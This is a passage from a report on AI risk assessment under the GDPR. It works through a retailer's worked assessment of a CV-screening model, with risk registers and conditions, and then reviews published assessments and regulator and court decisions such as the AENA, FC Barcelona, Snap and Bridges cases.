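The head of IT puts the chance of a breach that exposes the whole archive at 2% a year, because one of 50 comparable retailers had such a breach last year. With 60,000 files, the expected number of people affected is 1,200 a year. If the retailer deletes applications after one year, the archive shrinks to 12,000 files and the expected number falls to 240.

In most years the retailer would expose nobody, but a single breach would expose all 12,000 people.

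Shorter retention removes four-fifths of the expected harm but doesn't change the rating. The likelihood for each person whose file is in the archive is still 2%, and a thief who gets a scanned driving licence can still use it for identity theft. The team rates that harm as "significant", so the grid gives "high" for both retention periods.

The retailer doesn't need the scans, because a manager can look at a driver's licence on the first day of work. Without the scans, a thief would get only CVs and contact details. The team rates the harm from that as "limited", which lowers the risk to "medium". A team that looked only at ratings might delete the scans but still keep the other files for five years. The retailer should delete the scans and also keep the other files for a shorter time.

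### Drift

Applicants may start to write their CVs with the same AI tools, so that the wording no longer distinguishes them. The model could then drop qualified people more often, even though nobody has changed it. The team can't say how likely this is in a given year, so it enters "unknown", which counts as too high under the directors' rules.

Regular checks make the question less important. After the review of borderline cases, 7,500 applications remain on the rejection list, and up to 116 of them, or about 1.5%, are from qualified people. Each quarter, a recruiter who can't see the scores reads a random 400 of these applications and should find about six qualified people. If the recruiter finds 12 or more, the retailer stops using the model and reads every application until the supplier finds the cause.

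If nothing has changed, a quarterly sample will contain 12 or more wrongly dropped applicants by chance about once in 40 quarters. If the number of wrongly dropped applicants has doubled, one sample has about a 58% chance of revealing it, and two samples have about an 83% chance. If a doubling went unnoticed for a whole year, another 116 qualified applicants would be wrongly dropped, or 6% of all qualified applicants. That is a "low" likelihood with "limited" severity, so the residual rating is "medium" even if drift is certain.

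Six people a quarter are too few to compare women with men, so the retailer has to repeat the full test once a year to make that comparison.

### Rejections nobody can explain or contest

The retailer's standard rejection letter thanks applicants for their interest but doesn't explain the decision. The Spanish Ministry of Labour and Social Economy points out in its guide to algorithms at work that job candidates may believe a person made the decision. An applicant who believes this has no reason to ask about a model, so they cannot report that it misread a foreign diploma.

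This would affect 9,000 of the 12,000 applicants, or 75%. With a "very high" likelihood and "limited" severity, the rating is "high".

The model also raises a legal problem that a rating cannot settle. If nobody reads the remaining 7,500 applications, rejecting them is probably a solely automated decision of the kind the GDPR restricts. The GDPR makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for entering into a contract, but the retailer could hardly rely on it, because its recruiters have managed to read every application so far.

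The retailer therefore has a recruiter spend about two minutes on each of these applications, decide, and note which requirement the applicant does not meet. In the letter, the retailer states that requirement, mentions the model and offers a review by a different recruiter. In a trial of 200 letters, 10 (5%) name a requirement that the applicant did meet, so the likelihood of a wrong explanation is "low" and the residual risk is "medium".

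The team hasn't tested whether these brief reviews save any of the 116 qualified people from rejection, so it assumes they save none. But if that assumption is correct, the recruiters are probably only confirming what the model proposes, and an authority could still treat the rejections as automated.

### Reuse for monitoring staff

The archive contains applications from about 3,000 people the retailer hired over the past five years. A manager could compare their old scores with their sales figures, or run the model on current staff to decide whom to watch or dismiss.

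A model that ranks applicants could easily be adapted to rank staff. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, describe a real company's tool that uses productivity and other data to rank current employees for vacancies, whether or not they have applied. That company assessed the tool for this purpose and informed its staff, whereas the retailer has told its applicants only about recruitment.

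Whether the data is reused depends on what the retailer's managers decide, so no statistic can show how likely it is. The team enters "unknown" for the likelihood. Because someone could lose their job, it enters "significant" for the severity.

A written ban would be easy to ignore, so the retailer adds technical barriers. The system deletes a person's score on the day they are hired, and the model accepts files only from the application form. Managers could still ask the supplier to remove these barriers, but the contract requires the data protection officer to be involved in any such request. The team considers reuse "unlikely" after these changes, which makes the risk "medium".

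### The completed register

| Risk | People affected | Baseline | Mitigations | Owner | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | 800 qualified women a year | Low × limited = medium, but over the limits on the gap and the total | Remove the proxy; review 1,500 borderline rejections | Head of recruitment | Medium; 8 women lost to the difference |
| Breach of stored applications | 60,000 people in the archive, later 12,000 | Low × significant = high | Delete files after one year; stop storing licence scans | Head of IT | Medium; 240 people a year expected |
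| Drift | 1,800 qualified applicants a year | Unknown × limited = over the limit | Blind sample of 400 rejections each quarter | Head of recruitment | Medium |
| Rejections nobody can explain or contest | 9,000 rejected applicants a year | Very high × limited = high | A recruiter decides and gives a reason; second look on request | Head of recruitment | Medium |
| Reuse for monitoring staff | 3,000 current and former employees | Unknown × significant = over the limit | Delete scores on hiring; block other sources of files | Head of human resources | Medium |

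The multiplication signs only show which row and column of the grid the team used. All five residual risks have the same rating, so the last column would not help the directors decide where to spend more money. They would have to look at the numbers of people instead.

### The decision

The directors reassess proportionality before they decide, because the mitigations take time. Recruiters now need 300 hours for the forwarded applications, 150 for the borderline ones, 250 for the short looks and 160 for the quarterly samples. If 225 applicants ask for a second look, at 15 minutes each, that adds 56 hours. The total is 916 hours, so the model saves 284 hours a year instead of the expected 900.

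At €40 an hour, that is worth about €11,000. If the licence costs more, the retailer loses money on the project. The directors still consider it proportionate, because applicants will get an answer after one week instead of three and every rejected applicant will receive a reason. Other directors might reasonably disagree.

Using the EDPB template's option of conditional approval, they write:

> The retailer may use the model once it has met four conditions. First, the supplier has removed the feature "months since last job", and in a full trial on last year's files, by recruiters who have not read them before, the gap between women and men is at most two percentage points and the process drops at most 150 qualified people. Second, the retailer has deleted all applications older than one year and all licence scans, including those in its backups. Third, recruiters have time to look at every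 proposed rejection, and a colleague is available for second looks. Fourth, the head of IT has tested that the system deletes scores on hiring and refuses files from other sources. The retailer will repeat the affected parts of the analysis if a quarterly sample contains 12 or more qualified people, the yearly test shows a gap of more than two points, the short looks rescue nobody in a whole quarter, the supplier retrains or replaces the model, a breach or near miss occurs, or anyone proposes to use the model or its scores for another purpose. The directors will review the decision after twelve months in any case.

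### Which assumptions would reverse the decision

| Assumption | Value used | The decision changes if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of qualified women dropped after removal of the proxy | 14% | It is above 16% |
| Share of wrongly dropped women whom the review recovers | 50% | It is below 43%, with men still at 50% |
| Severity of losing an interview through discrimination | Limited | It is significant |
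| Yearly chance of a breach of the whole archive | 2% | It is 10% or more |
| Short looks at the remaining rejections | Real decisions | Recruiters only confirm the model's proposals |

The weakest factual assumption is that the review helps women and men equally. That holds only if equal shares of them are near the borderline. Women whom the model misjudges badly may be far below it, where nobody reads their applications carefully. If the review recovered half of the men but only a quarter of the women, 84 women would still be dropped. Their rate would be 10.5%, 4.5 points above the men's, and the excess would be 36 women instead of 8. The trial was too small to rule out a share nearly that low, because 10 recovered women out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 27% to 73%.

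The breach estimate is also uncertain. One breach among 50 retailers is consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 10.6%, which would make both the likelihood and the rating "high". At that chance, the expected number of people affected would be about 1,270, slightly more than the original estimate for the five-year archive. An insurer with data on several hundred companies could narrow the range.

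More data would not settle the severity of discrimination. A colleague who thinks unequal treatment is worse than the loss of one interview could rate it "significant". The residual risk would then be "high", and the retailer would have to consult the data protection authority before starting. With 7 women instead of 8, the likelihood would fall just below 1% and the rating would be "medium" again. Since the rating depends on a contested judgement and a single applicant, the retailer would be wise to ask the authority for its view anyway.

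All the error rates also depend on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background*, which describes a study of recruitment software at the staffing company Adecco, looks for bias in the human expert as well as in the software. Suppose the retailer's recruiters overlooked 100 qualified women last year, and the model would drop them too because it learned from similar decisions. The model would then drop 244 of 900 qualified women, or 27%, and the original gap would be 15 points instead of 6. The retailer could check for this by having outside recruiters judge a sample of files with names and dates removed.

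### Barberá's assessment of a chatbot

Researchers have published several worked assessments of other systems. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues apply a questionnaire and a matrix to a system called LoanLens in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (2025). Trasarti, Savella and Pratesi test their method on an AI-based hiring system in *A case study of the FRIA project* (2025). Barberá's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) contains a third assessment, which is useful here because it uses the same grid as the retailer.

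Barberá's main example is a company that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions using its customer database. She identifies eight risks, such as a data breach, unlawful storage and failure to respect people's rights over their data. Most of them are breaches of a rule, whereas the retailer's register starts from what happens to people.

She gives each risk fictitious scores. For every risk, the seven likelihood scores average between 2 and 2.28, which counts as "low". All eight severities are rated "significant", so all eight risks are "high" on the grid.

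This uniform result comes largely from Barberá's rule on "stoppers", the seven criteria whose highest score sets the severity. One of them, the nature of the fundamental right affected, scores 3 for every risk, so the others could have changed the severity only with a score of 4. A plain average would have given 1.81 to 2.27, or "limited", and all eight risks would have been "medium". With eight identical ratings, the company can't tell which risk to treat first.

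The same rule would probably reverse the retailer's decision. Barberá's scale gives a 3 to purposes that are legitimate but of questionable proportionality, such as profiling for credit scoring. If ranking applicants also gets a 3, the severity of unequal errors is "significant", and the retailer has to consult the authority. Deleting old applications would not change the retailer's score on her scale, because 60,000 and 12,000 people both fall into the band from 1,000 to 100,000.

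After mitigation, all the chatbot's risks are "medium", which Barberá calls "not yet acceptable". The retailer ends with the same rating on the same grid but goes ahead, because its directors set a different limit. Barberá doesn't publish the new scores behind the chatbot's lower ratings, so readers can't check how much each measure reduced the risks. For the remaining risk, one option she lists is to reconsider whether it is within the organisation's tolerance and document the justification. That option is risky because a company could use it to move its limit after seeing the result.

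Some of Barberá's acceptance criteria are better than the retailer's. One requires that attempts to find out whether a person was in the training data succeed less than 1% of the time, and that outside auditors confirm this where the data are sensitive. The retailer has set no such limit for its model, although someone might be able to extract details of past applicants from it. Another of her criteria is too strict to apply literally. It rejects any risk that "can result in a violation of data protection regulations", and almost any system that stores personal data carries such a risk.

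### A Catalan assessment of a tool that ranks staff

The Catalan authority tested its FRIA model on real cases, including the staff-ranking tool described by Mantelero and colleagues. This tool is much closer to the retailer's model than a chatbot is. It uses four machine learning models to estimate how well each employee would suit a vacancy, and lists the employees in order of suitability for the human resources department, which makes every decision itself.

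The company assesses three rights separately, using the four Catalan indicators:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall | Added measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Medium | Low | Low | None |
| Non-discrimination and gender equality | Low | Medium | Low | Training against over-reliance on the results |
| Workers' right to information and consultation | Medium | Low | Low | None |

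The company puts the severity of discrimination on the second of four levels, as the retailer did, but for different reasons. It rates the harm itself "medium" but the effort needed to reverse it "high", because an error might be discovered only after someone else has the job. The retailer's team didn't consider that possibility, and it is a good argument against the team's "limited" rating.

The ratings are low mainly because the company takes into account the controls it already has. These include 144 controls from a Spanish guide to auditing AI, an earlier DPIA and checks by several internal teams. As with the EDPB's "inherent risk", a reader can't see how high the risk would be if these controls failed.

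The biggest difference is in the evidence. The company rates discrimination as unlikely because it has verified that the system is not biased, but the published case contains no error rates for women and men. A supplier of the retailer's original model could have said the same after testing only overall accuracy. The 12% and 18% figures came to light only because someone counted the results for women and men separately.

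Training, the only added measure, is also weak, given that the professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory AI despite a warning. The case includes no estimate of what the training will achieve and omits the template's table for residual risk. Participants in another Catalan case, on predicting which students will drop out, found residual risk one of the hardest parts of the assessment.

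The Catalan case treats workers' right to information as a separate risk, which the retailer's register does not. The company in that case therefore had to check whether it had told staff representatives about the tool's purpose, logic and consequences. The retailer interviewed its staff representatives about the risks but never recorded whether it owed them that information, so it should add this to its list of legal duties.

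Mantelero and colleagues present the cases as the participants wrote them, not as models of best practice. They report that experienced staff can complete a first round in two or three three-hour meetings. The retailer's analysis would take much longer, mostly because recruiters have to reread applications for the full trial. A company that can't spare the time could test a few hundred files first and treat the gap between women and men as unknown until it has a usable result.

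## How regulators and courts have judged risk assessments

The retailer chose its own grid and limits, and decided itself that losing an interview is a "limited" harm. If a rejected applicant complains, a data protection authority may read the DPIA and decide whether it is adequate, even though the GDPR lets the retailer choose the method. Authorities have done this in several published cases. Most concern facial recognition, and in most the organisation had written an assessment it considered adequate. None concerns the AI Act's rules on risk management or FRIAs, because those do not apply yet.

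### FC Barcelona's low ratings

In March 2023, FC Barcelona asked its members to update their details online. Members had to scan an identity document and take a selfie while moving their head. Software then converted the selfie and the document photo into biometric vectors (lists of numbers that describe a face) and compared the two. One member complained to the Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD, that they had expected an ordinary selfie and couldn't finish the process without the face check.

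FC Barcelona had analysed the risks before the launch, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The club first checked whether official lists required a DPIA, then whether the project involved large-scale monitoring, and finally answered a questionnaire about the technology, the context and the suppliers. It rated 14 of 17 risks "low" and the other three "negligible", and concluded that the system posed no significant risks.

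The AEPD called the analysis "clearly defective" and published a fine of €500,000 in March 2026. One fault was that the club's description of the processing listed names, identity numbers and an "image (photograph)", but not the biometric data that the software derived from the image.

This omission may help to explain the ratings, which the AEPD thought too low for such sensitive data. A team that believes it is handling only a photo can in good faith rate a leak as "low", since many people publish photos of themselves. A leaked biometric vector is more dangerous because it can help someone recognise or impersonate a person, and people can't change their face like a password. A better rating scale would not have helped the club, because the team would have applied it to the wrong data.

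The AEPD also found the club's proportionality test circular. The club assumed it would use the face comparison and then asked whether that was proportionate, without asking whether something less intrusive would do. An alternative existed, since members could also update their details in person at the club's offices.

In its defence, the club cited the AEPD's own earlier guidance, which had treated biometric data used to confirm someone's identity as falling outside the GDPR's specially protected categories. The AEPD dropped a separate charge about those categories, but held that the guidance made no difference to the DPIA, because Article 35 depends on whether the processing is likely to pose a high risk. It applied a maximum of €10 million and set the fine at 5% of that, taking into account that the club had acted negligently rather than deliberately, had sought no profit and had suspended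 the face check after the first complaint.

### AENA and the alternative it dismissed

AENA, which runs Spain's main airports, let passengers register their faces so cameras could identify them. The AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública* describes cameras at security checkpoints, boarding gates and self-service bag drops. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) lists eight airports, including Madrid and Barcelona.

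The AEPD fined AENA €10,043,002 for a single infringement of Article 35, according to the agency's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026), published in Spain's official gazette. The law firm CMS says this exceeded the agency's previous record, a €10 million fine on Google. The AEPD also suspended AENA's biometric processing until the company completes a proper DPIA.

AENA had carried out DPIAs, but CMS reports that they did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. TodoAlicante (2025) reports that the AEPD found that AENA had no valid DPIA before the processing began and had not justified why the processing was necessary.

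The most detailed account in English is PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures*. It gives the wrong fine and attributes it to breaches of two other articles, so its other details should be treated with some caution. It reports that the AEPD had suggested contactless identity cards as an alternative. AENA agreed that the cards would identify passengers equally well, but argued that they would not improve passenger flow enough.

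That can be a legitimate argument, but it needs evidence. Suppose a card reader takes eight seconds per passenger and a camera takes five. AENA would then have to explain why saving three seconds justifies collecting passengers' facial data. If it defines the purpose as the fastest possible boarding, the fastest technology will always seem necessary. Evidence like the retailer's trial of three yes-or-no questions was missing here.

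PPC Land also reports that AENA had not shown which of the risks it identified still lacked adequate safeguards, or who would review the assessment, how often and after what changes. A controller can't make a large risk look small by dividing a project into trials. AENA argued that its three pilots and the later operation were separate projects, but the AEPD treated them as one because they had the same purpose and similar procedures.

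AENA had also consulted the AEPD twice in 2020, during the pilots. The consultations did not protect AENA and may have counted against it, because the AEPD concluded that AENA had known since then that it had to demonstrate proportionality.

AENA (2025) replied in a press statement that it had completed its assessments before each programme began, that passengers had consented and that no data had leaked. It said it would challenge the fine in court, so the AEPD's view may not be final.

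Other controllers can read the AEPD's decision but not the whole case file. When someone requested the file, the AEPD refused, partly because it contains risk analyses and describes weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A team can therefore learn what the authority objected to, but it can't compare its own assessment with the full one in the file.

### Snap's revised assessment

UK decisions do not bind authorities or courts in the EU, but they can be persuasive because the UK kept a version of Article 35 when it left.

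Snap released My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat, to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to everyone on 19 April, according to *Other decisions* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, some as young as 13.

In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI before the launch, particularly to children (ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023)). Snap then revised its DPIA, and the ICO checked the new version against the four mandatory contents of a DPIA and found no infringement (ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), dated 21 May 2024). The ICO took no further action, so Snap had nothing to appeal.

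The revised assessment is the only one in the main cases here that eventually passed. *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, by the law firm Anthony Collins, reports that it dealt specifically with teenage users and explained how, and how much, each measure would reduce the risks. Writing "We filter harmful answers" would not meet that standard, but stating that the filter blocks 90 of 100 harmful test answers, and that the other ten mostly concern diets, would come closer.

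The ICO had also suspected Snap of breaking the duty to consult it about a high residual risk, because Snap had recorded a view that the processing was high-risk. Snap submitted witness statements and other evidence that it had recorded this view in error. The ICO accepted this and concluded that Snap had not needed to consult it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' Out-Law News.

Snap was lucky that the ICO found it compliant as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the chatbot's first release, because a DPIA is due before processing starts. FC Barcelona was fined even though it suspended its face check after the first complaint. The ICO made no finding on other questions, such as whether Snap kept the data for too long, so it did not approve the chatbot as a whole.

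### One police assessment before two courts

South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of people in public places with a watchlist, and Edward Bridges challenged this in court. In 2019 the Divisional Court found that the force's documents, including its DPIA, "just about passed muster", in the words of Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the same DPIA was deficient.

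The Divisional Court had set out a test for such cases. As the Court of Appeal quoted it, a controller fails if its assessment starts from something "demonstrably false" or if its approach is "clearly lacking". This leaves the controller some room for judgement, so a court applying the test would not reject a DPIA merely because the judges would have estimated a likelihood at 8% instead of 5%.

Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had neglected the risks to freedom of assembly and expression. Someone who expects a camera at a demonstration may stay at home. The Information Commissioner, who took part in the case, also criticised the DPIA.

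The Court of Appeal relied mainly on a different problem, which was that the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had assumed in its DPIA that these rules were adequate, so it neither assessed the risks this freedom created nor proposed measures against them. It had tried to deal with privacy but had started from a mistaken view of the law. The city could make the same mistake if it carefully rated the chance of a wrong score but never decided which employees may see the scores or what they may use them for.

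The judges also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. The force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for buyers of machine learning software, because it means they must find out whether a product discriminates even if the supplier claims trade secrecy. That supports the retailer's decision to demand error rates in its contract.

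The judgment is slightly less directly relevant to the GDPR than the Snap decision because it applied the UK's rules on police data, which implemented a separate EU directive. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to automated facial recognition. The police force did not appeal.

### What went wrong, by kind

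The AEPD fined LaLiga, Spain's professional football league, €1 million for failing to carry out a DPIA before introducing biometric checks at stadium entrances. LaLiga challenged the fine in court, according to Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics*. The GSMA, which organises the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, had a DPIA for the face check at the event's entrance, but the AEPD found it superficial and fined the organisation €200,000 (TechPlugged's *GSMA fined for failing to carry out DPIA on biometric data collection*). The AEPD rejected the GSMA's request for reconsideration.

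The Spanish data-protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona over its use of facial recognition in its shops. Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR* reports that the chain's DPIA did not cover the risks to employees, who walked past the same cameras every day. The fine also covered more serious breaches, including the lack of a legal ground for using biometric data. The fourth case is France Travail, the French employment agency described earlier, which had identified most of the right security measures but had not put them in place.

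| Kind of failure | Case | What the authority or court objected to |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | LaLiga | No DPIA for the biometric checks |
| Adequate assessment only after launch | Snap | First version too weak on generative AI and children (provisional finding) |
| No real test of necessity | AENA, FC Barcelona, GSMA | Less intrusive ways to identify people not properly considered |
| Ratings without good reasons | FC Barcelona | Low ratings that did not reflect the sensitivity of biometric data |
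| Risks or people left out | Mercadona, South Wales Police | Employees; the risks of officers' wide discretion |
| Controls that existed only on paper | France Travail | Security measures planned but never carried out |

None of these decisions was made because an assessment considered only the organisation's own losses. Mercadona comes closest, but its assessment left out only one group of people. The mistake may not be rare, though, because an assessment that made it would probably also lack a proper description of the harm to people, and an authority could object to that without asking whose losses the assessment considered.

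The most common failure in the table is a missing necessity test. This is a problem for organisations that put most of their effort into the risk matrix. AENA could have estimated every likelihood precisely and still lost, because the AEPD was asking why the company needed to scan faces at all.

An authority usually reads a DPIA because somebody complained or something went wrong, so the table can't show how common each failure is among DPIAs in general. Five of the eight cases are Spanish decisions on facial recognition. None of the eight depended on a measured error rate, which would be the main issue for the housing software and the retailer's model.

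Audits give a slightly better idea of how common weak assessments are, because auditors choose which cases to examine. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, and only three met all of its basic requirements. The auditors looked at management, privacy, data and IT security, so the result reflects more than the quality of DPIAs. Nine algorithms are also too few to estimate a national failure rate. Still, the result suggests that the weaknesses in the Spanish cases are not confined to organisations that attracted a complaint.

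### Whether a method can fail on its own

No authority or court in these cases rejected an assessment only because of its method. The AENA decision comes closest. According to PPC Land, the AEPD criticised the company for relying solely on GESTIONA, a free online tool that helps controllers prepare a DPIA. The AEPD had published the tool itself, so controllers cannot assume that an authority will accept an assessment made with its own tool.

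The AEPD made several criticisms, and this one concerned how AENA had used the tool. A florist and an airport operator answer much the same questions in a general tool. Those questions can prompt AENA to consider alternatives, but the tool has no data on how long a passenger needs to scan an identity card. If AENA had added a comparison of alternatives using such data, the AEPD would have had much less reason to criticise its use of the tool.

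The same is true of FC Barcelona's questionnaire. The AEPD objected to what the club had left out, and the club could have left out the same things if it had used the EDPS grid or the Catalan indicators.

Regulators and courts seem to care whether a reader can see how the facts led to the rating. The retailer put the yearly chance of a breach at 2% because one of 50 comparable retailers had suffered one. An authority might object that the sample is too small or that the 50 companies were not comparable, but it can see where the number came from, which it could not do if the retailer had written only "low".

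This could change if the pending GDPR reform leads to a binding common methodology. An authority might then object that a controller had not followed the official method, even if the analysis was otherwise sound.

### Does enforcement reward paperwork?

A common complaint about DPIAs is that authorities punish bad documents rather than harm to people, so companies spend money on better documents. AENA made a similar complaint, saying the AEPD had fined it over a "formal obligation" although nobody's data had leaked.

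Some of the evidence supports the complaint. The AEPD told the person who requested the AENA file that it had neither produced nor commissioned any study of the biometric system. The agency judged the company's reasoning and apparently did not measure how often the cameras were wrong or how easily someone could steal the data. In the FC Barcelona case, the AEPD fined the club over its assessment but dropped the charge about the use of the biometric data itself.

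The Snap case fits the complaint best because its outcome depended on the document. The regulator opened an investigation, Snap revised its DPIA, and the regulator closed the case without ordering any change to the chatbot. Snap may still have improved the chatbot while rewriting the DPIA, and explaining each safeguard well makes it harder to pretend that an ineffective one works.

Regulators have examined both the content of risk assessments and whether organisations carried out the measures in them. The AEPD rejected the documents of FC Barcelona, AENA and the GSMA because of their content. The French authority fined France Travail, which had listed mostly the right measures but had not carried them out. A company that read only the French case would conclude that it should spend its money on carrying out measures, and could overlook the quality of the assessment itself.

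Besides the fine, the AENA decision imposed a suspension. While it applies, the company may not scan any passenger's face until it has shown that the scanning is necessary. That duty is more than a formality, because a passenger whose face should never have been collected loses something even if the company stores the data securely.

An assessment also gives an authority grounds to act before anyone is harmed. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 the AEPD formally warned Tools for Humanity, an iris-scanning company, about its plans in Spain, and that the quality of its DPIA was again a central issue.

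The events after Bridges also suggest that a ruling about a missing check can lead an organisation to carry it out. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned tests of facial recognition software from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which published the results in 2023. The software falsely matched Black people more often at looser settings, but the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at stricter ones. South Wales Police did not have this information when it wrote its DPIA, and could now use it to choose a safer setting.

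The complaint is therefore right about how authorities work but too pessimistic about the results. Authorities mostly judge what an organisation wrote, and a well-written assessment of a harmful system may never attract their attention. They could reduce this weakness by asking for test data more often. In the retailer's case, an authority could request last year's 12,000 applications with the model's scores and count how many qualified women and men the model would have dropped.
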